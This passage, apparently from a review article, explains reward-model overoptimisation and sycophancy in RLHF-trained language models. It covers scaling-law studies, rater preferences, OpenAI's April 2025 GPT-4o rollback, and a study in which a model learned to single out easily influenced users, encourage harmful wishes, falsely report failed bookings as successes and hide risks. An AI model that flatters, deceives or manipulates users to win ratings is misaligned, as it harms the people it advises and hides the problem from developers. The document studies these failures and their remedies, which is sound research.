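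| 1 | 1.22 | 12% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 20 | 55 | 86% |

The raters prefer agreement only 55% of the time, but the most heavily optimised model agrees 86% of the time. If the raters had preferred corrections 55% of the time, the same amount of optimisation would have cut agreement to 0.2%.

In practice, rewards vary both among answers that agree with a false belief and among answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues show that when training optimizes strongly for reward, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh corrections that score better on average. The effect nearly disappears if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training then has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

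### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training so hard on an imperfect measure of quality that the measure rises while quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it with language models from the GPT-3 family in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

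One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. To measure how far this moves the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the judge's average score changed by

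- R = d(a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d(a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Both depend on the reward model. For illustration, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. Choosing the best of 148 answers gives a KL divergence of 4, so d is 2 and R reaches its peak of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and R falls to 0.75. The predicted reward would still be rising, so someone who watched only that number would think the answers were still improving.

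Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Results for single questions were less consistent. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the highest predicted reward went to "A sponge", which the judge scored at 0.48. Among 100, it went to an answer about a tornado, which the judge scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, it went to an answer about a pothole, which the judge mistakenly scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55.

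Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the predicted reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and the quality and noise are normally distributed with the same spread, half of any predicted gain is real, so quality keeps rising, only more slowly than predicted.

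Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing.

Later studies found similar patterns elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their theory, the best possible gain grows roughly with

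√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. If comparisons are the bottleneck, going from 1,000 to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the gain by only about 41%. Letting K grow faster than ln M risks overoptimisation without raising the possible gain. The predicted effect of M fitted their experiments well, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

All three studies used an AI model in place of a human judge. The results therefore show what happens when training exploits differences between the reward model and the judge it learned from. They don't cover mistakes in the judge's own preferences, which a better reward model would reproduce more closely.

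### Why raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A sycophantic assistant might accept a false claim, praise weak work or abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human preferences are a source of sycophancy. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the predicted probability by more than about six percentage points.

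In a separate test, crowd workers compared answers that helpfully corrected a misconception with convincing answers that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The workers could not look anything up, and they were not the users who had stated the false beliefs.

Optimising answers against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Shapira and colleagues found a possible reason. For each question where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made a model agree more often on those questions and less often on the others.

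Agreeing with the user is the right response when the user is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its analysis of three collections of human comparisons. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who compared the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
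|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. This is good evidence against the idea that raters simply prefer flattery. But even a weak preference can have a large effect after strong optimisation, and the 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena is not small. Community Alignment shows that human comparisons need not have this bias, though the datasets differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

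Raters have a stronger reason to reward agreement when the advice is about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a story to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

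The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those with the sycophantic model felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more, so a system trained on such ratings would learn to give worse advice.

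### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

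The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI knew what it had changed, but its explanation of the result was partly a guess:

| Part of the update | What OpenAI did | What OpenAI suspected |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the problem |
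| Mix of rewards | Combined the new reward with existing ones | The changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check |
| Memory | Changed how the model used it | Memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases |

The earlier account attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes a test that removed the thumbs ratings and kept the other changes, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused.

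OpenAI also said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested a related feature, placing a profile of the user just before the question, and found that it raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model. These users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had used user approval both as part of the training signal and as evidence that the training had worked. If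 users reward flattery, the training signal and the test results can both improve while the advice gets worse.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception or personality, even when user tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. When it released GPT-5, whose main model succeeded GPT-4o, OpenAI reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy.

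### Finding the users who are easy to influence

A chat assistant often knows something about the person who will rate it, while a model rated by paid strangers usually does not. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model could learn to do with this information. They used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to the simulated users and was then trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

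| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | News that the booking had worked | Claim success after a failure, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

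In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users easy to influence. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with everyone else. It identified them from background details in the conversation, even when those details did not describe them as gullible.

Such targeting can raise a model's average rating. Suppose 98% of users rate an honest reply +1, and the other 2% rate it −1 because they want encouragement, which they would rate +1. A model that is honest with everyone averages 0.96, while one that encourages the 2% and is honest with the rest averages 1. Training favours the targeted policy, but the average rating rises by only 0.04, so a company could easily miss the change.

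Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved scores on safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence. The second was to have another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their trips.

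Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the harm. In the therapy setting where 2% of users were easy to influence, the trained model scored the same as the original.

The researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward harmful replies, so the study cannot show how many real users would do the same. They also acknowledge that the setting with harmful advice was unrealistic. Real users rate very few answers, so a group making up 2% of users might provide too few ratings for a model to learn from, unless its members rate unusually often. But the study is strong evidence that training can teach a model to single out and exploit a small group whose ratings reward harmful behaviour, if the model can recognise its members.

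### What reduces the problem

The usual defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early. It could keep the policy from moving far past its peak, but at any given KL divergence the judge's score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In the earlier example, lowering t from 20 to 1 would keep agreement at 12% but also reduce how much the model learned from the raters' good judgements.

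Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty that applies only when the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias and leave agreement at 10%. They derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it. They cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a program that reliably detects agreement with false beliefs, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

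Fresh ratings help when the reward model is wrong but the raters are right, because people can mark down a new trick when they see it. Gao and colleagues estimated, but did not test, that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × ln k to the judge's final score. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × b × d, and 16 rounds twice as much. Fresh ratings are much less useful when the raters reward bad behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' study, users rated the latest model in every round, and its behaviour still got worse.

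Developers can also train several reward models and lower the reward when the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which such methods reduced overoptimisation, though one of these studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that the methods did not eliminate it. Disagreement can reveal errors that differ between reward models, but models trained on the same biased ratings are likely to share the bias.

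Ratings given later can reveal some false successes. A traveller whose booking failed will find out at the airport, if not before. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it had no results to report yet. Even a rating based on the outcome can reward harm. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, users rated the model after acting on its advice, and those who had enjoyed the harmful activity tended to give high ratings. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became surer that they were right, so they might stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

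A company could also keep user approval out of training and use it only as a check. Training would then not directly reward higher approval, so a change in approval would be easier to interpret. None of these studies tested this approach, and it may not be enough. Users who tried the GPT-4o update early seemed to like it, so their approval could have hidden the problem even if OpenAI had never trained on it. A check for sycophancy needs to measure something other than approval, such as how often the model corrects a user's false belief.
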